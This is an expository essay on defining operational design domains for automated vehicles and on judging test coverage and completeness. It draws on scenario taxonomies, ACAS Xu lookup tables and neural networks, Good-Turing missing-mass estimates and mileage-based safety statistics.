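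Both defaults resemble Reiter's closed-world rule, because they turn a missing entry into a definite answer. The restrictive default treats the list of permitted conditions as complete, while the permissive default treats the list of prohibited conditions that way. The permissive assumption is harder to justify outdoors, where nobody can list everything that might cause trouble. ASAM recommends the restrictive default for a specification as a whole, partly because engineers are unlikely to have designed a vehicle for a feature they didn't foresee. It accepts the permissive default for very wide ODDs. In either case, it advises designers to state numerical limits, because a permissive specification that omits lane width would allow an ordinary car to drive down a lane 1.5 metres wide.

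Designers can also add permissive rules to a specification without noticing. In ISO's taxonomy, a designer who lists a zone, such as a mapped area with a boundary, includes everything inside it that the specification doesn't explicitly exclude. If the shuttle's designers list the campus loop as a zone, they also include the Friday market beside the library.

A restrictive default excludes scooters from the shuttle's ODD because nobody listed them, but the shuttle's ODD check doesn't detect them. The shuttle tests conditions on the attributes it measures, and none of those attributes records scooters, so every condition can hold while a scooter rides past. The default may then help an investigator establish afterwards that the shuttle was outside its ODD, but it does less to protect the rider.

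### From places to events

An ODD specifies what may be present but not how any of it behaves. Engineers create a scenario by adding behaviour to part of the ODD, such as a narrow road with parked vans. They then develop the scenario in increasing detail, for which ISO names four levels: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, and an abstract scenario has roughly the same content in machine-readable form. A logical scenario has parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, so that a simulator can run it.

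| Level | Shuttle example (figures invented) | What the designers discard |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | Events that fit no type, or two types at once |
| Logical | Pedestrian at 0.5–2 m/s, 2–30 m ahead; shuttle at 5–20 km/h | Values outside the ranges, and details with no parameter |
| Concrete | Pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, 4 m ahead; shuttle at 18 km/h | Every other value inside the ranges |

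The 40 scenario types divide continuous traffic into separate episodes. If a cyclist overtakes the van just as the pedestrian steps out, the event belongs to two types and may be harder to handle than either one alone. The ranges also exclude unusual pedestrians, including anyone who runs.

A range still contains infinitely many values, so designers usually divide it into bands, which hides differences within each band. Suppose one band is 15 to 20 km/h. In the invented example used earlier, the shuttle stops within 5 metres from 20 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the shuttle needs about 3.2 metres to stop from 16 km/h and 4.5 metres from 19 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 4 metres ahead, a test at 16 km/h ends safely and a test at 19 km/h ends in a collision. Both tests fall in the same band, so a team that ran only the slower one would mark the whole band as passed.

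### Sixteen million combinations

Even a coarse description allows many combinations of values. If the shuttle's designers choose 12 attributes with four values each, there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, combinations. A thirteenth attribute with four values would raise this to about 67 million. Ruling out one value, such as heavy rain, would remove only a quarter of the total. If each combination took one minute to simulate, simulating all those for the original 12 attributes one after another would take about 32 years.

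Pairwise covering designs are a standard way for software testers to reduce the number of combinations they test. In such a design, every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. For example, at least one test includes heavy rain at dusk and at least one includes heavy rain with a cyclist, but no test has to include all three. With four values per attribute, any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. Each test contains only one of those pairs, so the design needs at least 16 tests.

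At least 16 tests are needed, and designs with exactly 16 exist only for up to five attributes of this kind. For 12 attributes, 32 tests are enough. One way to build them starts by giving each attribute its own square in a five-by-five grid. The first 16 tests use a five-attribute design in which each row counts as a single attribute, so attributes in the same row take the same-numbered value. The other 16 tests do the same with columns. Any two attributes are in different rows or different columns, so at least one half of the tests contains all 16 pairs of their values.

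Cutting 16.8 million tests to 32 leaves out at least half of the 64 combinations of values that any three attributes can take. If the camera loses a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the person is wearing dark clothes, the tests may never produce the failure. Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. This is often reasonable for ordinary software, where a fault may depend on two settings, but it is less obviously true of camera images.

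### Adding frequencies

A covering design also does not account for how often each combination occurs. In the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that this makes it unsuitable for testing machine-learning systems. Such systems always make some errors, so a useful test measures their error rate, which depends on the mix of test cases.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but neither result describes how the program will perform where the customer uses it.

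Wiesbrock therefore proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD. The designers start with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the domain, their properties and their relations. They then state how common each value is by itself and describe dependencies as functions, for instance that it is usually warmer in summer. Algorithms then construct a complete Bayesian network from these statements. This is a diagram of linked probabilities from which a computer can draw test cases in realistic proportions. Testers can also use the model to decide when they have run enough tests for a stated quality target, and to check whether training data are balanced. The report uses automatic train operation as its example.

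A full probability distribution over the shuttle's 16.8 million combinations requires almost that many numbers, whereas the frequencies of the individual values require only 36, three for each attribute. But those 36 numbers don't determine how often values occur together. If it rains 10% of the time and is dusk 10% of the time, rain at dusk could occur anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, and the figure is 1% only if the two are independent. The designers therefore have to make assumptions about dependence, which matter most for rare combinations, where there are few observations to correct them.

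The probabilities also add up to one over the listed possibilities, which leaves no probability for the unlisted ones. Savage's Alice had the same difficulty with states missing from her list. Wiesbrock's method is best understood as a way to make a closed model representative, which is valuable if the list is good, though we may not have enough data to fill in the model.

### Cells and transitions

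Combinations of attributes describe single moments, but a machine that acts also needs a model of how one moment leads to the next. Engineers can build this model as a finite abstraction by dividing the continuous state space into finitely many cells. They draw an arrow from one cell to another if at least one real state in the first can lead to a state in the second within one time step.

In the braking example, one cell covers the states in which the shuttle is travelling at 15 to 20 km/h and a pedestrian is 3 to 5 metres ahead. Some of these states lead to a safe stop and others to a collision, so the cell gets an arrow to each outcome. The abstraction therefore still includes the possible collision, even though it no longer contains the exact speed.

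The one requirement on the arrows is that every real behaviour has a counterpart in the model. If the real system passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the cells containing those states must form a path along the arrows. A guarantee then transfers from the model to the system. If no path reaches a collision cell, no real run reaches a collision, because that run would have a corresponding path to a collision cell.

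Some paths in the model don't match any real run. The arrow from cell A to cell B may depend on a state at one edge of A, and the arrow from B to C on a state in B that can't be reached from A. The model then contains a path from A to C that no real run follows. A path to a collision may therefore show a real danger or only a side effect of coarse cells. The usual response is to use smaller cells, but this greatly increases the number of states. With seven variables and 20 cells for each, the model has 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, states. Halving the width of every cell multiplies this by 128, to about 164 billion.

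Coppola's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (2026), describes the aim as a model whose verification results and controllers carry over to the true system. Traditional methods need complete knowledge of the system's dynamics to determine the transitions between the model's states. When this knowledge is missing, Coppola starts the system from many sampled states, records its behavior for a fixed number of steps, and builds the model from the recorded sequences.

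This weakens the guarantee, because a behaviour that never appeared in the samples may be missing from the model. If no run in the model reaches a collision, engineers can conclude only that a new run is unlikely to reach one, provided that its starting state comes from the same source as the samples. Even that conclusion could be wrong if the samples happened to be unrepresentative. It also covers only runs as long as the recorded ones, unless the engineers know something more about the system. Coppola's case study is a charging protocol for a simulated lithium-ion battery, which engineers can restart as often as they like, but they cannot restart a real street from a few thousand random initial states.

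### Collision avoidance in the air

Engineers have done almost all of this construction for aircraft. ACAS X is a family of systems that detect when another aircraft is too close and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa is for airliners, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. The horizontal part of ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

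*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses seven variables to describe an encounter. The grid below comes from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

| Variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 41 |
| Direction in which the other aircraft lies | 39 |
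| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 12 |
| Time until the two lose vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

The first six rows give nearly 90 million states, and each previous advisory has a separate table of that size. The version Julian and colleagues used had 120 million grid points in total.

This description has no variables for wind, terrain or the other pilot's intentions, and it reduces the whole vertical situation to a single time. The grid removes further detail from the variables that are included. If the 39 directions are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 9.5 degrees apart, which is a gap of roughly 8,000 feet at a distance of 50,000 feet.

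Engineers then work out the best advisory for every grid point before any aircraft takes off. They treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. They assign costs to undesirable outcomes such as collisions and disruptive alerts. In outline, a computer then solves

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

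for every state *s* and advisory *a*. Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of each next state *s′*, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is over the next advisory *a′*. Q is therefore the expected total cost of giving this advisory now and the best advisories afterwards. The method, called dynamic programming, builds up the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it.

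In flight, the computer only has to look up the answer. It rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, reads the cost of each of the five advisories there and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. To allow for sensor errors, it looks up the costs for several possible states and weights them by how likely each state is. If there are several intruders, it can look up the costs for each one and combine them.

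These advisories are the best ones for the model, but that is a weaker property than the guarantee a finite abstraction gives. Rounding to a grid point doesn't ensure that every real encounter has a counterpart in the table. When Julian and colleagues ran the table in 10 million simulated encounters, about 1.5 in every 10,000 involved a near mid-air collision.

The original table was hard to store because it took hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the table's values varied smoothly, but it still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on older equipment, for which anything under 120 megabytes would be acceptable. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table, and the network took up 2.4 megabytes.

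Ordinary training made the network's scores accurate, but the top two advisories often scored so closely that small errors changed which came out best. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The single network was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

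The first set of small networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. That difference is too small to mean much, but such heavy compression did no detectable harm by this measure. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network's smooth output can be better than rounding to the nearest grid point, so the network may have made up for some of what the grid discarded. However, the network reversed the direction of its advice slightly more often than the table, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

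Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where no manoeuvre was needed, but on only 57–70% of the states that required one. An overall average would hide this difference, because most states need no manoeuvre. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90–94%, which came from one large network and the table used to train it. The two papers also use different grids, so the five networks may have learned from another version of the table. A mismatch isn't always dangerous, since it may be a weak left turn instead of a strong one. Still, a network that differs this much from the table needs its own safety evidence.

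Simulations can't examine every state, so researchers have also used formal methods. An algorithm called Reluplex turns a network and a forbidden result into a system of equations, then searches a chosen range of inputs for one that satisfies them. If there is none, the network can't produce that result within the range. The Reluplex paper defines ten properties that ACAS Xu should have and verifies them on some of the 45 networks.

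Boniol and colleagues checked those properties on the tables themselves. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory, though it dropped the costs that the system needs when there are several intruders. A computer can then search the whole diagram for a state that meets a property's conditions but has the wrong advisory.

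Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table, and every counterexample was a real entry in the original table. The Reluplex results covered only some of the networks, so they are consistent with these failures. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property is wrong. The table is optimal for a model with particular costs and probabilities, while the property states what an expert expects a sensible system to do. If they disagree, the expert may have overlooked something, or the model may leave out something the expert had in mind.

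The diagrams also suggest that vertical timing has little influence on the advisory, because the software that arranged the questions to make the diagrams small put those about vertical timing last. Julian and colleagues had used this variable to divide their networks, and Boniol and colleagues suspect that another division would have worked better.

### What the network responds to

The ACAS networks take in the same variables that the engineers used to describe the encounter. The campus shuttle's designers, by contrast, describe its surroundings in words such as "pedestrian" and "light rain", while its camera network takes in arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the two descriptions may not match. Their example is a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. A human list of road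 conditions would not have helped designers anticipate this error.

Ryan and McDermid conclude that tests organised around human categories can create false confidence. Fog and rain make driving hard for people, so designers test for them, but the network may have trouble with something people hardly notice. More data and a more detailed ODD would at best "plug a few more holes". They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it works, and then design protection for the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. It would require translating the network's internal representation back into terms a safety engineer can use, and the result might change whenever somebody retrains the network.

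*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* makes a related distinction between the distribution of things in the world, such as weather and road users, and the distribution of sensor data. As a camera ages, its images can change even though nothing in the ODD has changed. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests using the ODD to decide where and when to record, then collecting real data under varied conditions so that the recordings capture, by chance, details nobody specified. For the shuttle, this would mean driving the loop on wet mornings and bright afternoons throughout the year instead of staging each combination on a test track.

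That seems a sensible division of labour. The university still needs a list in human terms, because the people who decide each morning whether to run the shuttle can check for fog but not for a distribution of pixels. The objection applies to the next step, where a tester ticks off "light rain, pedestrian, dusk" after a few successful runs. Those runs show only that the network handled certain images that the designers grouped under that label. A pedestrian with a large umbrella belongs to the same group, but the network may process that image quite differently.

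## How much data is enough, and what does it say about the unseen?

Coverage is the share of the combinations on a tester's list, such as "light rain, pedestrian, dusk", that she has reached. Completeness is the degree to which the list contains the situations that occur. The shuttle's designers could meet all 40 of their scenario types in a month of driving and report 100% coverage. They could report the same figure even if five hundred scooters had passed the shuttle, because the list has no entry for scooters.

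Researchers don't use "coverage" and "completeness" consistently. *SCOUT* (2025), which describes a tool for checking driving data, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. That is much closer to completeness. Anyone who reads "95% coverage" therefore has to check what the percentage is measured against.

### Ways to reach 100%

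De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried several measures of coverage on highD, a public set of drone recordings of cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as if it were the automated car. A program then extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as "cut-in in front". They also defined 18 tags for details, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle behind in the left lane.

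Ten categories and 18 tags make 180 pairs. If N is the number of scenarios with a given pair, and the testers want at least n examples of each, then

coverage(n) = (sum over all pairs of the smaller of N and n) / 180n

The rarest pair occurred 12 times, so coverage was 100% at n = 10 but fell below 100% at n = 100 for the full set of tags. None of the 18 tags concerns the weather, and the score would have been the same if every recording had been made on a sunny afternoon.

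Another measure, the share of recorded time that belonged to at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the remaining time, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues found that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. They also point out that two very general categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would give 100% alone. A list of only those two categories would contain no information about what the other vehicles did.

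Their most useful measure is probably the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, though it gave the least flattering results. It reached 100% only for vehicles directly ahead within 10 metres. Vehicles two lanes away never counted, because no category gave them a main part. Designers can use a low score to find what their list of categories leaves out of their recordings, but not to find what the recordings themselves miss on the road.

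Coverage also depends on how finely the designers divide the list. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,104 hours of driving and cut it into 113,767 segments. When they classified the segments only by features of the road and its signs, coverage reached 100% after 12,233 segments. When they used every feature in their scheme, including traffic, weather and time of day, the same data covered 26% of the classes, and 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of these were nearly impossible in the simulator. For example, its only junction with a yield sign was on a small side road where traffic was never heavy. A low score may therefore mean that there was too little driving, or that the list includes many combinations that rarely occur.

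A vehicle may be unsafe even in a listed situation where it has passed a test, because the pass shows little beyond that particular test. Testers usually assume that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from one position would also complete it from the positions it passes through on the way. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined eight openly available autopilots and found that most of them violated this assumption or a similar one, that a vehicle which passes a hard test will also pass easier ones.

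The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't cope with its surroundings. It aims to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios small. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews 159 papers on generating test scenarios in light of the standard. It reports that the standard gives no metric for the completeness of scenario coverage, and that scenarios from existing techniques don't meet the standard's requirements.

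### How long to wait for a rare type

The designers can't inspect what their list omits, but they can ask how long they would have to watch the loop before an omission became unlikely. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of football stickers a child has to buy to complete the album.

Suppose that there are k scenario types and that each has a probability of at least p at every observation. The chance that one particular type fails to appear in n independent observations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). The chance that at least one of the k types fails to appear is then at most k times as large. If the designers want that chance to be no more than d, they need

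k e^(−pn) ≤ d, or n ≥ ln(k/d) / p

Suppose the designers guess that the loop has 200 scenario types, five times as many as they listed, and that the rarest makes up 1 in 10,000 observations (both figures invented). To have a 95% chance of seeing them all, they set d = 0.05. Then ln(200/0.05) is about 8.3, so they need about 8.3 × 10,000 = 83,000 observations.

The guess about k has little effect on the number of observations needed. With 2,000 types instead of 200, the designers would need about 106,000 observations, an increase of 28%. They can even do without the guess. Because probabilities add up to at most one, at most 10,000 types can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, and 122,000 observations are enough for any number of types up to that limit. The guess about p matters much more, because halving p doubles the number of observations needed. The calculation doesn't cover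 types with a probability below p, and there may be any number of those.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned the sticker problem into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed probability and scale down the frequencies of the known types to make room for it. A computer then draws types at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of runs. A team can stop once it has collected more observations than that without finding a new type.

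They tried the rule on four sets of frequencies, three of them fictional. The fourth came from US driving data, which other researchers had sorted by hand into six types. In one fictional motorway example, a team has 50,000 observations of 45 types. A hidden type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires 46,561 observations at the 99% level, so the team may stop. If the hidden type has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the requirement rises to 512,982, and the team has to go on collecting. (The exact sum for a single type that rare gives about 460,500. Both city examples in the paper agree with this, so the larger figure is probably an artefact of the simulation. The team would be far short either way.)

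Hauer and colleagues conclude from the 46,561 that, with 99% probability, no new type of that frequency exists. This slightly overstates the result. The 99% is the chance that the team would have seen such a type if it existed, and the calculation considers only one unseen type. If the road had 100 types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, 50,000 observations would have about a 50% chance of missing at least one of them.

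Hauer and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They assume the probability of the hidden type and the required confidence, and say suitable values are hard to choose in advance. The method also treats observations as independent, and the number of types depends on how someone groups the recordings. More data of the same sort may not help, since driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal situations common in mountains.

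### Types seen exactly once

The designers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much they are missing without assuming p or k. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the types nobody has observed yet, by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and to his colleague I. J. Good.

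To see why it works, imagine removing one observation from the log and asking whether its type appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that observation would have been a surprise to someone who had only the rest of the log. Doing this for every observation in turn gives the share that would have been surprises, and this is exactly the number of types seen once divided by n. The algebra agrees. A type with probability pⱼ appears exactly once in n observations with probability n pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

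Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. For large n, one observation more or less makes no practical difference.

Suppose the shuttle's log has 80,000 observations and 40 types that appear once (invented figures). The estimated missing mass is 40/80,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the shuttle makes 400 observations a day, it will meet a type new to the log about every five days. Chance might have produced 30 or 50 such single-appearance types instead of 40, so the true figure could easily be 1 in 2,700 or 1 in 1,600.

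The same log would show that the designers' earlier guess was wrong. If the loop had 200 types and none were rarer than 1 in 10,000, each would be expected to appear at least eight times in 80,000 observations, and the expected number of types seen exactly once would be about 0.5. The log has forty such types, so many types must be much rarer than the designers supposed. The number of types seen once is therefore evidence about how rare the rarest type is, which the coupon-collector calculation has to assume.

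The estimate relies on three conditions that are easy to break on a road. One is that the observations are independent. Schallau and colleagues took their 113,767 segments from only 100 simulated five-minute runs, each with up to 200 vehicles, and analysed each run from the point of view of every vehicle. This is a sensible way to get more data from a simulation, but if twenty vehicles pass the same odd event, it may appear in the log twenty times. It would then not count as a single sighting, so the estimated missing mass would be too low.

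The estimate also holds only if the world stays the same. The shuttle's log from before the hire company arrived contains no information about how common scooters would become. The person or software sorting the observations must also be able to record a new type. If the shuttle's software had only five kinds of road user to choose from, it would never record an unfamiliar type, and the estimate might be zero. Software that makes occasional random errors raises the estimate instead, because it adds types to the log that never existed.

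Missing mass measures how likely unseen cases are, not how much harm they would cause. If the missing mass is 1 in 2,000, the unseen cases could be people in fancy dress, whom the shuttle would correctly treat as pedestrians, or children lying in the road.

### The price of finer categories

Both calculations start from a division into types, which the designers choose. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, studied how this choice affects the amount of data needed. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from the highD recordings into 64, 128 or 256 categories, grouping scenes that it could reconstruct from the same stored pattern. With 256 categories available, the network used 253. The researchers then applied the stopping rule of Hauer and colleagues at the 95% level.

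| Categories in use | Scenes needed if the hidden type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the column for 1 in 1,000, going from 64 to 128 categories multiplies the requirement by almost eight. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of types made little difference, and Roßberg and colleagues say that their own result contradicts this. But the two results are compatible, because the requirement depends on the rarest type, known or hidden. In the motorway examples of Hauer and colleagues, all the known types were fairly common, so only the hidden one mattered. Finer categories usually include some very rare ones, and the collector has to wait for those too. Once the hidden type is rarer than all the known ones, as in the last column, the number of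 categories no longer matters.

The figures are rough. The planned precision would have required trillions of simulation runs, but Roßberg and colleagues stopped at 100,000. They also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. There were only 9,841 training scenes, and one of them may have determined the whole requirement for 128 categories, which is close to what a single category containing just one scene would produce.

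With more categories, the network reconstructed unseen scenes more accurately, and the manoeuvres that followed scenes in the same category varied less. But it did not get better at predicting whether a car would change lanes, and Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to find the best number of categories. A 2026 poster by Roßberg and colleagues restates the trade-off without new data.

The network also can't detect a new type of scene. It assigns every scene to the nearest of its stored patterns, however far away that is, so it would put a horse on the motorway into an existing category. The stopping rule requires that nothing new has been seen, so this network will always satisfy it.

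Designers who want a reassuring result can therefore get one easily by using broad categories. If the only category is "traffic", one observation completes the list. Reviewers should ask whether situations in the same category need the same response from the vehicle, because that is the purpose of grouping them.

### One surprise every million miles

Engineers can fix the problems that driving reveals, and many developers hoped that enough driving would eventually reveal nearly every problem. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, used simple numbers to show when that hope is reasonable.

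Suppose there are two worlds in which a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. In one, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and the vehicle meets each kind every 100 million miles. In the other, there are 100,000 kinds, and it meets each every 100 billion miles. In each world, a company drives one billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise it meets. The row on single sightings below follows from the numbers in Koopman's talk but is not in the talk itself.

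| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Hardly any surprises left | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of problem, the company sees each one about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all. If there are 100,000, it does as much work and fixes ten times as many kinds, but the vehicle ends up about 1% better. In this second case, which has a heavy tail, the company would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises. The 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing.

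Real roads probably produce a mixture of common and rare surprises. If half of the surprises came from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones, a billion miles of testing and fixing would take the vehicle from one surprise per million miles to about one per two million. After that, progress would almost stop. A company might see rapid improvement for several years and understandably expect it to continue when it was about to end.

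The argument assumes that each fix works and helps only with the kind of surprise that prompted it. A fix that also prepares the vehicle for similar surprises would make the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise less hopeless. For example, training a network on one sort of fallen load may help it with others. Fixes can also fail. Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a press report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that networks that learn the whole driving task at once may be hard to correct when they have learned something wrong.

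Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, but in his later essay he writes that the situations automated vehicles meet are expected to have a heavy tail. His main reason is that ordinary things combine in endless ways. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a road worker about to turn the sign round. A training set may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still lack that combination. He also observes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all.

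This argument is plausible and backed by industry experience, but it doesn't rest on a measured distribution. Schallau and colleagues found a long tail in their simulation when they looked at road layout and traffic together. Of the 175 classes that appeared, 15 accounted for 85,120 segments, while the other 160 shared 28,647. But a simulator's random settings produced those frequencies, and the classes were ordinary traffic situations, most of them harmless. The US data that Hauer and colleagues used had a similar shape, with one very common type and several rare ones, but its six types are far too coarse to show anything about events that occur once in a hundred million miles.

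A company with a large fleet could test this with its own records by counting the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. Koopman's two worlds produce the same total number of surprises, so the total can't distinguish them. But nearly every surprise repeats an earlier one in the world with 100 kinds, while nearly every surprise is new in the world with 100,000. For the latter, the Good–Turing estimate reproduces his result, because 990 kinds seen once in a billion miles implies a surprise of an unseen kind about every 1.01 million miles. The engineers would have to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and a company that wanted good news might define its kinds broadly. Even so, the proportion of dangerous surprises that repeat an earlier one would be more informative than the number of miles driven. Until someone publishes such counts, it is safer to assume a heavy tail, because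 a company that wrongly assumes a short list of kinds will stop looking too soon.

### Counting kilometres

Testers can judge a vehicle's safety without a list of situation types by letting it drive and counting its collisions. The count includes collisions caused by unlisted situations, even if nobody identifies those situations.

Simon Burton, a safety engineer then at Bosch, gives an example in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). German crash statistics suggest one collision per 3.85 million km. Burton says an automated vehicle would have to drive 11.6 million km without a collision before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it does at least as well.

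If collisions occur at a constant average rate, one every M kilometres, the chance of driving L kilometres without any is e^(−L/M). The testers want a distance so long that a vehicle no better than the target would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−L/M) = 0.05 gives

L = M × ln 20 ≈ 3M

With M = 3.85 million km, L is about 11.5 million km, which agrees with Burton's figure apart from rounding. A single collision during the test raises the requirement to about 18.3 million km. Even a vehicle twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of completing the 11.5 million km without a collision.

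Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the distances are much longer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety specialists in December 2025, Lorenzo Strigini agreed with the researchers' conclusion that anyone whose only evidence is driving without accidents has to wait a long time before claiming acceptable safety. He added that the reasoning assumes that the system and the way people use it don't change. Another participant replied that the calculation was correct.

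Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate previous experience. An update that improves the detection of cyclists may also make the vehicle brake later for pedestrians, and the kilometres driven before the update can't show this. Burton takes the strict view that the count has to start again after each change. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles that each drive 200 km a day (invented figures). The fleet needs 58 days to cover 11.5 million km. If the company updates the software every week, each version covers only 1.4 million km, and a week without collisions supports a claim of about 470,000 km between collisions.

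Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted that these assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation because it gives the best case, in which all the evidence is relevant. If a company's claim fails even in that case, it is too optimistic, and such claims are apparently still common.

After a software update, data about the surroundings are more likely to remain valid than data about the vehicle's performance. If 1 in 300 observations in the shuttle's log is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, new software doesn't alter that rate unless it changes the shuttle's driving so much that pedestrians behave differently. Recorded tests go out of date more easily. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap and gets too close to another car. A later version of the software keeps a larger distance and never enters the gap, so the same recording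 no longer tests a lane change. The engineers can keep their list of scenario types, but they have to generate new tests from it.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Restarting testing from zero after a small software change seems wasteful, and several researchers have looked for ways to use data from earlier versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. They used models that predict how the rate of disengagements, when a human driver takes over, changes as the software develops. A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), warns of the risks in extending such trends to safety claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more doubtful still about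 machine-learned software, arguing that using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim is probably infeasible because nobody can explain in detail how machine-learned models work.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor combine test driving with other evidence. She doesn't have to state a full set of starting probabilities. She states only what she can defend, and the method then assumes the worst arrangement of probabilities that fits her statement. Suppose she has confidence θ, based on the design and earlier checks, that the collision rate is at most a tenth of the target rate r. The worst arrangement puts all of θ at exactly a tenth of the target and the rest just above the target. After n kilometres without a collision, her confidence that the vehicle meets the target is at least

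θe^(−rn/10) / (θe^(−rn/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

With Burton's target and θ = 90%, she reaches 95% confidence after about 3.2 million km instead of 11.5 million. With θ = 50%, she needs 12.6 million km, so a weak starting belief doesn't reduce the distance. The reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure, and if that figure rests on the same closed list as the design, a gap in the list can make both wrong at once.

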